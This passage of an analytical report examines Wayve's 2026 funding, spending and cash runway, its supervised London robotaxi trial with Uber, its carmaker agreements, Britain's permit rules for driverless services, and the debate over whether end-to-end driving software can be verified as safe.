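The list of investors changed more clearly. The press had described a negotiation with two existing shareholders, but the final round had 14 named investors, including three of the carmakers Wayve hopes to supply. Microsoft took part but did not lead, and a SoftBank fund shared the lead with Eclipse and Balderton.

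## What Wayve spends and how much money it holds

When Wayve announced the Series D in February 2026, Kendall told Reuters that the company still had the "vast majority of the capital" from its previous round, which raised $1.05 billion in 2024. That is consistent with its accounts, which show that in August 2024 it had £886.6 million in the bank and was losing about £62 million a year. It has roughly quadrupled its staff since then, so its costs are now much higher. By a rough estimate, it had about $2.1 billion in cash in spring 2026, enough to last between two and six and a half years.

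### Why Wayve raised more money

Kendall explained that Wayve needs to look like a supplier that will last. He told Reuters that the company's "war chest" shows it can "not just launch products but maintain them in the market for decades".

"Decades" is about right for how long a car needs support, but carmakers typically build one generation of a model for only six to eight years. They choose the main suppliers a few years before production starts. The last cars built may stay on the road for another 15 years. If a carmaker builds a model from 2027 to 2034, someone has to fix faults and security holes in its software until about 2049.

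A software supplier may receive most of its money long before then. SoftBank Vision Fund's example uses $2,000 per car, which as a single payment spread over 15 years comes to $133 a year. The supplier has to pay for the later years from savings or from sales of newer products.

The Series D could not fund Wayve for the whole period from 2027 to 2049. Spread over those 22 years, it comes to about $55 million a year, less than Wayve lost in its 2024 financial year. But it can support the company through the years before licence fees arrive, when a carmaker has most reason to worry about choosing a start-up.

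Wayve probably also wanted to raise money while terms were good. Investors were keen on self-driving companies again in early 2026 and paid at least twice the 2024 share price. If Wayve had waited until it needed cash, it would have had to accept whatever terms investors offered then.

### The accounts to August 2024

Wayve's losses grew quickly even before the large rounds.

| Year to 31 August | Pre-tax loss | Staff | Loss per employee | Cash at year-end |
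|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £23.5 million | 134 | £175,000 | – |
| 2023 | £41.1 million | 202 | £203,000 | £118.3 million |
| 2024 | £62 million | 263 | £236,000 | £886.6 million |

The losses for the first two years come from City AM, and the 2024 loss comes from Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets*. CompTrack gives the 2024 cash balance and the increase over the year, and the 2023 balance is the difference between them. The company database Endole lists the same 2024 balance of £886.6 million.

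Wayve had no revenue in the 2023 financial year and no "material" revenue in 2024. CompTrack lists revenue of £142.3 million for 2024, but its revenue table is unreliable and also contradicts the site's own filing summary on staff and cash. Press coverage of the accounts doesn't separate research from other costs, but research and testing must have taken most of the money because Wayve had no product on sale.

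The staff figures for 2022 and 2023 are yearly averages. Tech.eu gives 263 as the headcount on 31 August 2024, but CompTrack lists that figure in the same series as the 202, so it is probably an average too. If so, Wayve had more than 263 people by the end of August.

The loss per employee rose by about a third in two years, so hiring alone doesn't explain the growth in costs. Wayve was also training larger models on more data, as its board noted in the 2023 accounts. Directors' pay was a small part of costs. The highest-paid director received £317,000 in 2024, up from £169,000.

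Wayve's cash use in 2024 was close to its pre-tax loss of £62 million. The Series C raised about £840 million at that spring's exchange rate, and Wayve's cash rose by £768 million over the year. If investors had paid in full by August, Wayve used roughly £72 million.

Wayve also owed little, with liabilities of £13.5 million against total assets of £908.7 million. In June 2026, CompTrack listed no registered charges, which are public records of loans secured on a company's property. Almost all the cash was therefore available to spend on the business.

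### The accounts for 2025

Wayve's next accounts run to 31 December 2025 and were due by 30 September 2026. Neither the press nor the public company databases appear to have published any figures from them.

These accounts will cover 16 months instead of 12 because Wayve's earlier financial years ended on 31 August, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD (10924127)*. Changing the year-end also delayed disclosure. British private companies normally have nine months to file accounts, so those to August 2025 would have been due in May 2026.

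The new loss covers 16 months, so multiplying it by three-quarters gives an annual figure to compare with the 2024 loss. A loss of £200 million, for example, would become £150 million.

The 2024 figures give some idea of what to expect. If Wayve had 550 staff on average over the 16 months and lost as much per employee as before, the result would be:

550 × £236,000 × 16/12 ≈ £173 million

That would leave about £713 million in cash at the end of 2025. The Series D won't be in the balance, because Wayve issued the shares in February 2026. If the loss was much larger, the estimates below are too generous.

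### From 263 staff to more than 1,000

Wayve had about 650 employees by July 2025, according to Tech.eu. It had opened testing and development hubs in Germany and Japan, and the recruitment firm Code ranked it Britain's fastest-hiring technology company that May.

SoftBank Vision Fund says Wayve has roughly 1,000 employees in 2026, while Tech.eu gave the number as 1,200 when it covered the employee share sale in July. Beauhurst still lists 500 to 999, which may be out of date or leave out staff abroad.

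At an annual loss of £236,000 per employee, a staff of 1,000 would mean a loss of £236 million a year, or about $320 million at $1.35 to the pound. The two higher headcounts differ by 200 people, who would add another $64 million.

The cost per employee could have risen or fallen since 2024. Engineers who adapt software to a particular car need less computing than researchers who train new models, which would lower the average. But Wayve now has to test its software to the standard of a consumer product, which would raise it.

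### Computing

Computing is probably one of Wayve's largest costs after staff, but neither Wayve nor Microsoft appears to have published what Wayve pays for Azure.

The CoreWeave agreement, announced on 9 November 2026, gives Wayve access to Nvidia's recent Blackwell AI chips for simulation as well as training. Silvius Rus, Wayve's senior vice-president of engineering, said the company deploys only models that outperform those already on the road, EconoTimes reported. Wayve must therefore also pay to train and test models that never reach customers.

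方 (2026), in *CoreWeave 擴大 AI 雲端版圖 聯手英國 Wayve 進軍自駕領域*, reported that CoreWeave and Wayve had not disclosed their contract's price, number of processors, computing capacity or minimum spend. Wayve was already a customer for Weights & Biases, CoreWeave's software for tracking AI experiments. It is unclear whether the new processors will replace some of the capacity Wayve rents from Azure or add to it.

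An invented example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. At an assumed $3 an hour for each processor, running 1,000 of them all year would cost:

1,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $26 million

Ten thousand processors would cost about $263 million, close to the estimate for everything Wayve now spends. The agreement could add modestly to Wayve's costs or nearly double them. Multiyear cloud contracts often require customers to pay for reserved capacity even when they don't use it, which would make this cost hard to cut in a bad year.

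### How long the money could last

Wayve hasn't published a cash balance for 2026, but the 2024 accounts provide a starting point. Between the end of August 2024 and the Series D announcement, it probably had about 600 employees on average. At the 2024 loss per employee, it would have used:

600 × £236,000 × 1.5 years ≈ £212 million

That leaves about £674 million ($910 million), equal to 87 per cent of the Series C, which is consistent with Kendall's "vast majority". Adding the $1.2 billion from the Series D and $60 million from the April extension, then subtracting two months of costs, gives about $2.1 billion at the end of April 2026.

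The table shows how long that would last at three rates of net spending, meaning how much Wayve's cash falls in a year after counting any interest and revenue. Uber's conditional $300 million is in a separate column.

| Net spending a year | Assumption | $2.1 billion lasts until | Uber's $300 million would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million | 1,000 staff at the 2024 loss per employee | Late 2032 | 11 months |
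| $500 million | Hiring and computing raise costs by more than half | Mid-2030 | 7 months |
| $1 billion | Costs triple | Mid-2028 | Less than 4 months |

The lowest rate is probably already too low, given the July headcount and the CoreWeave contract. The middle rate seems the most realistic for the next few years. Spending $1 billion a year would be a steep increase, but it is possible, since by the same estimates Wayve's annual loss nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026.

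The starting balance could also be too high. The company register doesn't account for $160 million of the Series D, and if Wayve never received that amount in cash, its money would run out about four months sooner at the middle spending rate.

These dates help to test Kendall's reason for raising the money. Without the Series D, Wayve's $910 million would have lasted until about the end of 2028 at the lowest spending rate, and only until the end of 2027 at the middle one. A carmaker signing a contract in 2026 would have depended on a supplier that might run out of money around the time the carmaker's new model went on sale. With the Series D, Wayve's money would last until 2030 at the middle rate, a few years into production of the first Nissan cars.

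That is a real improvement for a carmaker, but it is less than half of a typical production run. Wayve will need substantial licence income by then, or more money from investors. One possible source is a stock market flotation, which Kendall told Reuters remained the long-term plan, though Wayve still had to "earn the right to have that conversation".

### Whether licensing needs less capital

In the copy of the funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve argues that working with carmakers and ride-hailing companies, "rather than vertically integrating", lets it expand around the world "with lower capital intensity". By this it means that it should need less investment to grow by the same amount than a company that runs its own cars.

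Wayve saves a lot on robotaxis because Uber will own the cars. At $75,000 per car, the middle of the range Khosrowshahi gave for Uber's Lucid vehicles, 10,000 robotaxis would cost $750 million, excluding depots, chargers, cleaning and repairs. Wayve's whole Series D would buy 16,000 cars at that price.

Uber will expect a return on the cars it buys, so Wayve will probably get a smaller share of each fare than it would if it ran the service itself.

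The Chinese company WeRide is a partial comparison. It had about 3,400 L4 vehicles at the end of July 2026, more than 1,800 of them robotaxis. WeRide's half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六個月的中期業績公告* (2026), report operating expenses of $147.6 million for the first six months of the year and another $32.3 million in direct costs of the products and services it sold. That is a combined rate of about $360 million a year, only slightly more than the lowest estimate for Wayve, which has no fleet of that kind.

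Research and development made up 80 per cent of WeRide's operating expenses. At this stage, training software to drive costs more than running the cars, and licensing does not reduce that expense.

WeRide isn't a pure fleet operator, however. It describes its robotaxi business as "asset-light", works with Uber in several markets, and also sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers. It probably pays its engineers less than Wayve does. Companies also spread the price of a car over several years of expenses, so a half-year result understates the cash spent on a growing fleet.

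Waymo is closer to a pure operator. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone. Reuters reported in July that Waymo needed more than a decade of development to reach about a dozen cities. Some of Waymo's money paid for years of research that later companies could learn from, so the gap between Waymo and Wayve isn't entirely due to their business models.

WeRide's results are also somewhat encouraging for Wayve. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 30.6 to 36.6 per cent in a year. WeRide attributed the rise partly to its higher-margin systems for carmakers, and it delivered about 30,000 of these systems in the second quarter. But it lost $116.4 million in the half-year, on revenue of $51.0 million. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $96 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *WeRide's 2025 revenue surges by 90% YOY with robo-taxi expansion*.

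Because Wayve licenses the AI Driver, it also has to pay to adapt it for each customer and support every version. A fleet operator with one or two types of vehicle can avoid this cost.

The better argument for licensing is that many carmakers can share one development bill. General Motors, Ford and Stellantis gave up expensive efforts to build their own self-driving cars. If Wayve spends $500 million a year and its customers sell 100,000 cars a year with its software, the cost is $5,000 per car. At a million cars, it falls to $500. With a licence fee of $2,000, Wayve would need its software in about 250,000 cars a year to cover that spending. No car on sale to the public uses its software yet.

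## What the money is meant to put on the road

When Wayve announced the Series D in February 2026, it said it would use the money for commercial robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and L2+ software in consumer cars from 2027. It wants the same software to reach L3 and L4 later, but gave no dates. By early December, Wayve's robotaxis were carrying passengers in London with a licensed driver in every car, and two carmakers had signed production agreements.

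Wayve published no budget for any of these projects. Only Uber's $300 million of the $1.5 billion has a specific purpose, and it is conditional on robotaxi deployment. Wayve can divide the rest as it likes, and much of its spending helps both products because they come from the same large neural network. Kendall hinted at the company's priorities in the announcement: "Autonomy will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone".

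| Stated purpose | Date given in February | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi trials with Uber | 2026, starting in London | Supervised rides in London since 3 September |
| Robotaxis in more than 10 markets | None | One confirmed launch, London |
| L2+ software in consumer cars | From 2027 | Production agreements with Nissan and Mercedes-Benz |
| L3 and L4 software | None | Both carmakers' programmes are for driver assistance |

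### The London robotaxi service

The London robotaxis are Ford Mustang Mach-Es with cameras and radar. Passengers who request an ordinary Uber may get a robotaxi at no extra cost. They can make this more likely through a setting in the app, or switch to a conventional car before the robotaxi arrives. Wayve says the cars go anywhere in London except the airports. Greater London covers about 600 square miles, which is a large area for a new service, though having a human driver on board makes it easier to serve.

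*Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (Sandle, 2026) put the fleet at fewer than 20 cars. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, had approved up to 15 for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

More than 140,000 Londoners had already signed up for rides by the launch, according to Wayve and Uber. If each car makes 20 trips a day, a fleet of 15 can offer:

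15 cars × 20 trips × 365 days ≈ 110,000 trips

The trial could therefore end before everyone on the list has had a ride. The service will bring in very little money at this size, but it will give Wayve experience with paying passengers. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told Sandle that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government".

London is hard to drive in, with narrow streets, bus lanes and many cyclists. But it is a poor test of Wayve's claim that its software can adapt quickly to new cities, because the company has trained on London's roads since 2018. A launch in a city where Wayve has little local data would test that claim better.

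### Tokyo, Stellantis and the promise of 10 cities

Tokyo should come next. Under the memorandum that Uber, Nissan and Wayve signed in March, Nissan supplies the cars for a pilot there. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reported that the Tokyo pilot would also have human supervisors, and described it as if it were already under way. That was probably premature, because Khosrowshahi had listed Tokyo in August among the launches still to come in 2026, and at the London launch Kendall spoke of introducing the AI Driver to the public "for the first time". It is unclear whether passengers in Tokyo have been able to book rides since then.

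In June Wayve agreed to put its software in Stellantis-built robotaxis that will join Uber's network, Claims Journal reported. Stellantis had invested in the Series D four months earlier without a production contract. At the time, its chief executive, Filosa, mentioned the company's "AV Ready Platforms", vehicles it is preparing for driverless use.

A driverless (L4) car needs backup steering, braking and electrical power because, unlike a supervised car, it has no one behind the wheel to help stop it if the main brakes fail. Wayve's plan with Uber relies on carmakers to build such vehicles in large numbers, and Stellantis could become one of the first to supply them. Reuters' July report on the deal mentioned no city or launch date.

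Wayve has met the only robotaxi deadline in its February announcement, a London launch in 2026. The announcement set no date for reaching "more than 10 markets", but Kendall told Reuters that the plan was 10 cities during 2026. Wayve has opened one city for certain and perhaps two, so it would need eight or nine more by the end of December to meet that target.

Kendall may have been more ambitious in the interview than in the written announcement, or Reuters may have applied London's date to the whole list. The written announcement is safer to quote. The taxi trade magazine PHTM repeated its version in June, describing London as the first city for commercial Wayve rides "before a planned expansion to more than ten cities globally", again without a date. A "market" can also mean a country or region, so 10 markets and 10 cities may be different targets.

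Uber's robotaxi service in Zagreb, which opened in August, doesn't count towards Wayve's total. If Kendall's comment in London was accurate, the public had not yet ridden in any car with the AI Driver when the service opened.

### Consumer cars from Nissan and Mercedes-Benz

Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Claims Journal that the company plans to introduce Wayve's software in Japan on the Elgrand, a large people carrier, in its 2027 fiscal year, which runs from April 2027 to March 2028. Wayve gives the date as "from 2027", but the launch could come in early 2028 and still be on Nissan's schedule.

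The Elgrand people carrier alone would bring in little revenue at first. If Nissan sold 30,000 a year with the software and paid the $2,000 per car that SoftBank Vision Fund uses in its example, Wayve would receive $60 million a year, about an eighth of the $500 million it may soon be spending. The larger sums depend on Nissan extending the software to its best-selling models. Wayve also expects launches in other countries, but the Elgrand is the only model Akashi named.

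Mercedes-Benz signed its production agreement in September 2026 and plans to use the AI Driver within two years, so its first cars with the software could arrive as late as September 2028. According to Popa, the two companies have already connected the software to Mercedes-Benz's hardware, MB.OS operating system and map interfaces. The integration matters because the driving software has to exchange information with the car's other systems, such as navigation and controls.

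The agreement covers "point-to-point driving assistance" in cities and on motorways. The car drives from start to destination while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Mercedes-Benz gave no SAE level, but a system that needs constant supervision is Level 2, even if it can handle the whole journey.

Mercedes-Benz's own Drive Pilot allows the driver to look away at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane of a German motorway, behind another vehicle and at temperatures above 4°C, Popa reported. Wayve's system will work on far more roads, but the driver will have to pay attention on all of them and deal with any mistakes. Mercedes-Benz restricts Drive Pilot to a few predictable situations because the car must cope with mistakes itself until the driver takes back control.

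Both production programmes therefore belong to the first stage of Wayve's plan. An L3 version of the AI Driver would have to recognise situations it can't handle and give an inattentive driver enough time to respond. Good performance at L2+ would help prepare for that but wouldn't prove that the software can do it.

### The licence for a supervised robotaxi

Britain has two legal routes for a service like the one in London. Wayve and Uber chose the older one, which treats the robotaxi as a private hire vehicle, or minicab. Under this route, the operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority, Autonomous Vehicle International explained. TfL inspected the modified Mach-Es and licensed them in August.

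On this route a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to take over, and stay legally responsible throughout the journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, called the reason "legal rather than technical". The licence does require a driver, but that doesn't mean the software is ready to drive without one. The other route requires evidence that the software can drive alone, and nobody outside the two companies and the regulators knows how strong Wayve's evidence would be.

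Companies can run ordinary trials without paying passengers on any public road under a government code of practice if a competent person is ready, able and willing to take control. These trials need no special permit, but the vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the Department for Transport to the London Assembly.

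### What Wayve needs to remove the driver

The newer route has been open since 15 May 2026, when part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force. The government began accepting applications a week later, according to PHTM's *Britons closer to booking driverless taxis and buses* (2026). A driverless passenger service needs three approvals, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out:

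- The Vehicle Certification Agency issues a special order that exempts the car from rules it can't meet. One example is the rule against leaving a motor vehicle unattended, which a taxi with nobody in charge would break.
- The transport secretary adds the vehicle to an official list of those that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances.
- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants the operator an automated passenger services permit, provided that the local licensing authority consents. In London that authority is TfL.

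The first two approvals are the main test of the technology. The software must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The software must also do all the driving without anyone monitoring it. Staff in a remote control room may send the car guidance but can't drive it.

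Applicants have to submit a safety case, a structured document that explains why the risk is acceptable and supplies the evidence. The government can ask to see the software drive before it accepts an application. Once a pilot begins, the operator has to report serious incidents within 24 hours.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) says an applicant for the passenger permit must prove good repute, financial standing and operational competence, among other things. It expects the first permits to last no more than 12 to 18 months. The Series D should help Wayve prove its financial standing, although Uber, as the fleet's owner and operator, may be the company that applies.

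No operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September, according to Popa. Neither Wayve nor Uber appears to have announced a permit since. When The Next Web asked about driverless rides, Maredia said the process was "still playing out" and gave no date.

### TfL's power to refuse

TfL can block a driverless taxi service in London, but it can't delay one indefinitely. Government guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), gives a local authority six weeks to answer after the DVSA asks for its consent. If the authority doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. A reasoned refusal ends the application, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides no specific right of appeal.

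National agencies judge whether the car can drive safely, so the authority doesn't have to. It can consider the number of vehicles, the area they serve, where they stop and what they do between trips. For example, a robotaxi that circles empty streets while waiting for a booking could add to congestion even if it never made a driving error.

TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, has warned that the national scheme risks "cutting across London's devolution powers", according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. Connick defended the division of roles, citing the need for consistent safety standards across the country, and wrote that the government had no plans to change it.

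Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, said in August that she would not expect TfL to consent to full autonomy "at this stage", because the committee still had questions about protecting passengers. Her committee examines TfL's work but doesn't make its licensing decisions. Public opinion may add to the pressure on TfL. In a YouGov survey that the London Assembly published, 42 per cent of Londoners opposed introducing robocabs, and their worries included road danger and technical failure.

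Sandle mentioned delays at TfL among the barriers to a driverless service, but TfL has moved faster on supervised cars. In June, Lord told the Assembly that no autonomous vehicle could yet meet the private hire requirements, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. Two months later, TfL licensed Wayve's vehicles.

The government intends to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027, around when TfL's one-year trial ends. Once the full Act is in force, any driverless passenger service will in effect need the permit. Wayve could start a driverless pilot earlier if it gets the three approvals. Waymo, which already runs driverless cars in 14 American cities, also plans to offer rides in London in 2027, so Wayve may lose its head start if it has to wait for the full Act.

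### The May memorandum with the government

On 12 May 2026 Wayve signed an agreement with the Department for Business and Trade on introducing self-driving vehicles. Under the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Wayve will share what it learns from passenger services to help the government write regulations. Wayve also promised to create skilled jobs and support British suppliers. The department will look for "supportive local authorities" where Wayve could operate, and promote British AI abroad.

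The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no public money, so it adds nothing to the $1.5 billion. It also doesn't give Wayve a permit, because the business department signed it, and the transport department and its agencies decide whether a car can operate without a driver.

Its most practical benefit may be outside London. The department's introductions could help Wayve find a council that wants robotaxis and might agree to them more readily than TfL. Operating in a new area would also suit Wayve's software, which is supposed to adapt quickly to unfamiliar streets.

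*Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech* (Lancefield, 2026) reports that Business Secretary Peter Kyle called the partnership an example of "backing high-growth British scale-ups". The government also holds a small stake in Wayve through the British Business Bank. It is therefore promoting a company it partly owns while its transport agencies judge whether the company's technology is safe, which is a good reason to keep the two jobs in separate departments.

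### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Regulators and carmakers have to decide how much to trust a trained network whose decisions are hard to explain. In Claims Journal's July article, Wayve and Waymo disagree about this, mainly over rare situations, which no company can list in advance.

Wayve's engineers argue that written safety rules are weakest in these situations. Suppose a car is programmed never to cross a solid white line. The rule works well until a lorry breaks down in a narrow street and a police officer waves traffic around it. Programmers can add an exception for police officers, but at the next obstruction a builder may be directing traffic, or nobody at all. Badrinarayanan said that the logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in unexpected conditions, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

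Waymo also uses end-to-end AI, but adds maps and written rules. The company told Reuters that a learned model can't ensure the safety of a large fleet by itself. One advantage of written rules is that engineers can check them, for example by confirming that a program always brakes when its sensors detect an object within a certain distance. Engineers can test a neural network on thousands of examples, but it might still make a different decision in a slightly different scene.

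This matters more as the fleet grows. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles, a test fleet of 10 cars might never encounter it, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would do so about once a day.

Wayve has a partial answer to the objection. Its system also produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies paths it classifies as safe, which gives engineers something to inspect besides the steering. But the map comes from the same AI system that drives the car. If that system fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist could be missing from the map too, and a dangerous path would look safe. A separate check built differently is less likely to make the same mistake.

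Nissan's reservations carry weight because, as a customer and shareholder, it has good reason to praise the software. Akashi called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His team is still assessing it before the Elgrand launch. A carmaker needs to know why a car behaved badly to fix the fault and convince a regulator that it is fixed. With an end-to-end system, engineers can retrain the network on similar situations, but they then have to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

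The two outside experts Reuters interviewed took neither company's side. Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, thought end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and bring to market, but said, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought Wayve's way of handling unusual situations was one of several that might work. He expected that deploying driverless cars safely across the United States would take at least another decade and require new inventions.

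Waymo currently has the better evidence, since it runs driverless services in many cities with its mixed design, but this doesn't show that an end-to-end system can't work. Tesla's few driverless cars in Austin also rely on an end-to-end network and may eventually provide a comparison, though Tesla uses only cameras and Wayve also uses radar.

The dispute matters less for Wayve's first consumer cars than for its robotaxis. An L2+ system can go on sale while experts still disagree because a driver is there to correct it, though that driver may stop paying attention after the system has driven well for months. The lack of a proven way to check the software is a much bigger obstacle to L4, where no driver is supervising the system.

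### What evidence Wayve could offer

Wayve's 500-city tour measured how widely its software can drive but did not measure how safely it drives. To assess safety, a regulator would need the rates of collisions and human interventions, and the conditions in which Wayve measured them.

The London trial could supply some of this evidence. Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, said in a comment published by the University of Warwick that the "immediate value" of the supervised stage was the safety evidence it could generate. He added that nobody should assume a technology tested elsewhere is ready for London.

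Collision figures from such a small fleet will reveal little about its safety, however. If 15 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they will cover about 550,000 miles in a year. If careful human drivers in London had one injury collision every million miles, they would probably have none over that distance, or perhaps one. A year without injuries therefore wouldn't distinguish excellent software from mediocre software.

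Under a standard statistical rule, Wayve's cars would have to drive about 3 million miles without a collision to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one per million miles. Fifteen cars driving a combined 550,000 miles a year would take about five and a half years to cover that distance. Even then, the result would apply to the software and the human supervisor together, because the supervisor prevents some of the collisions.

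Interventions happen more often than collisions, so they provide information sooner. But a nervous supervisor takes over more often than a relaxed one, and not every intervention prevents an accident. Wayve can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done if the supervisor hadn't taken over. The British pilot scheme accepts evidence from virtual testing if the applicant shows that the simulator is suitable, so Wayve doesn't have to do all its testing on real roads.

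Supervised rides can also show how passengers and other road users react to the cars. In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), Khastgir called the gradual rollout "both responsible and realistic" and cited his group's experimental evidence that riding in such a vehicle is the most effective way to build trust in it. That trust could help Wayve with the Londoners who oppose robocabs, but passengers learn almost nothing from a smooth ride about a failure that occurs once in a million miles.
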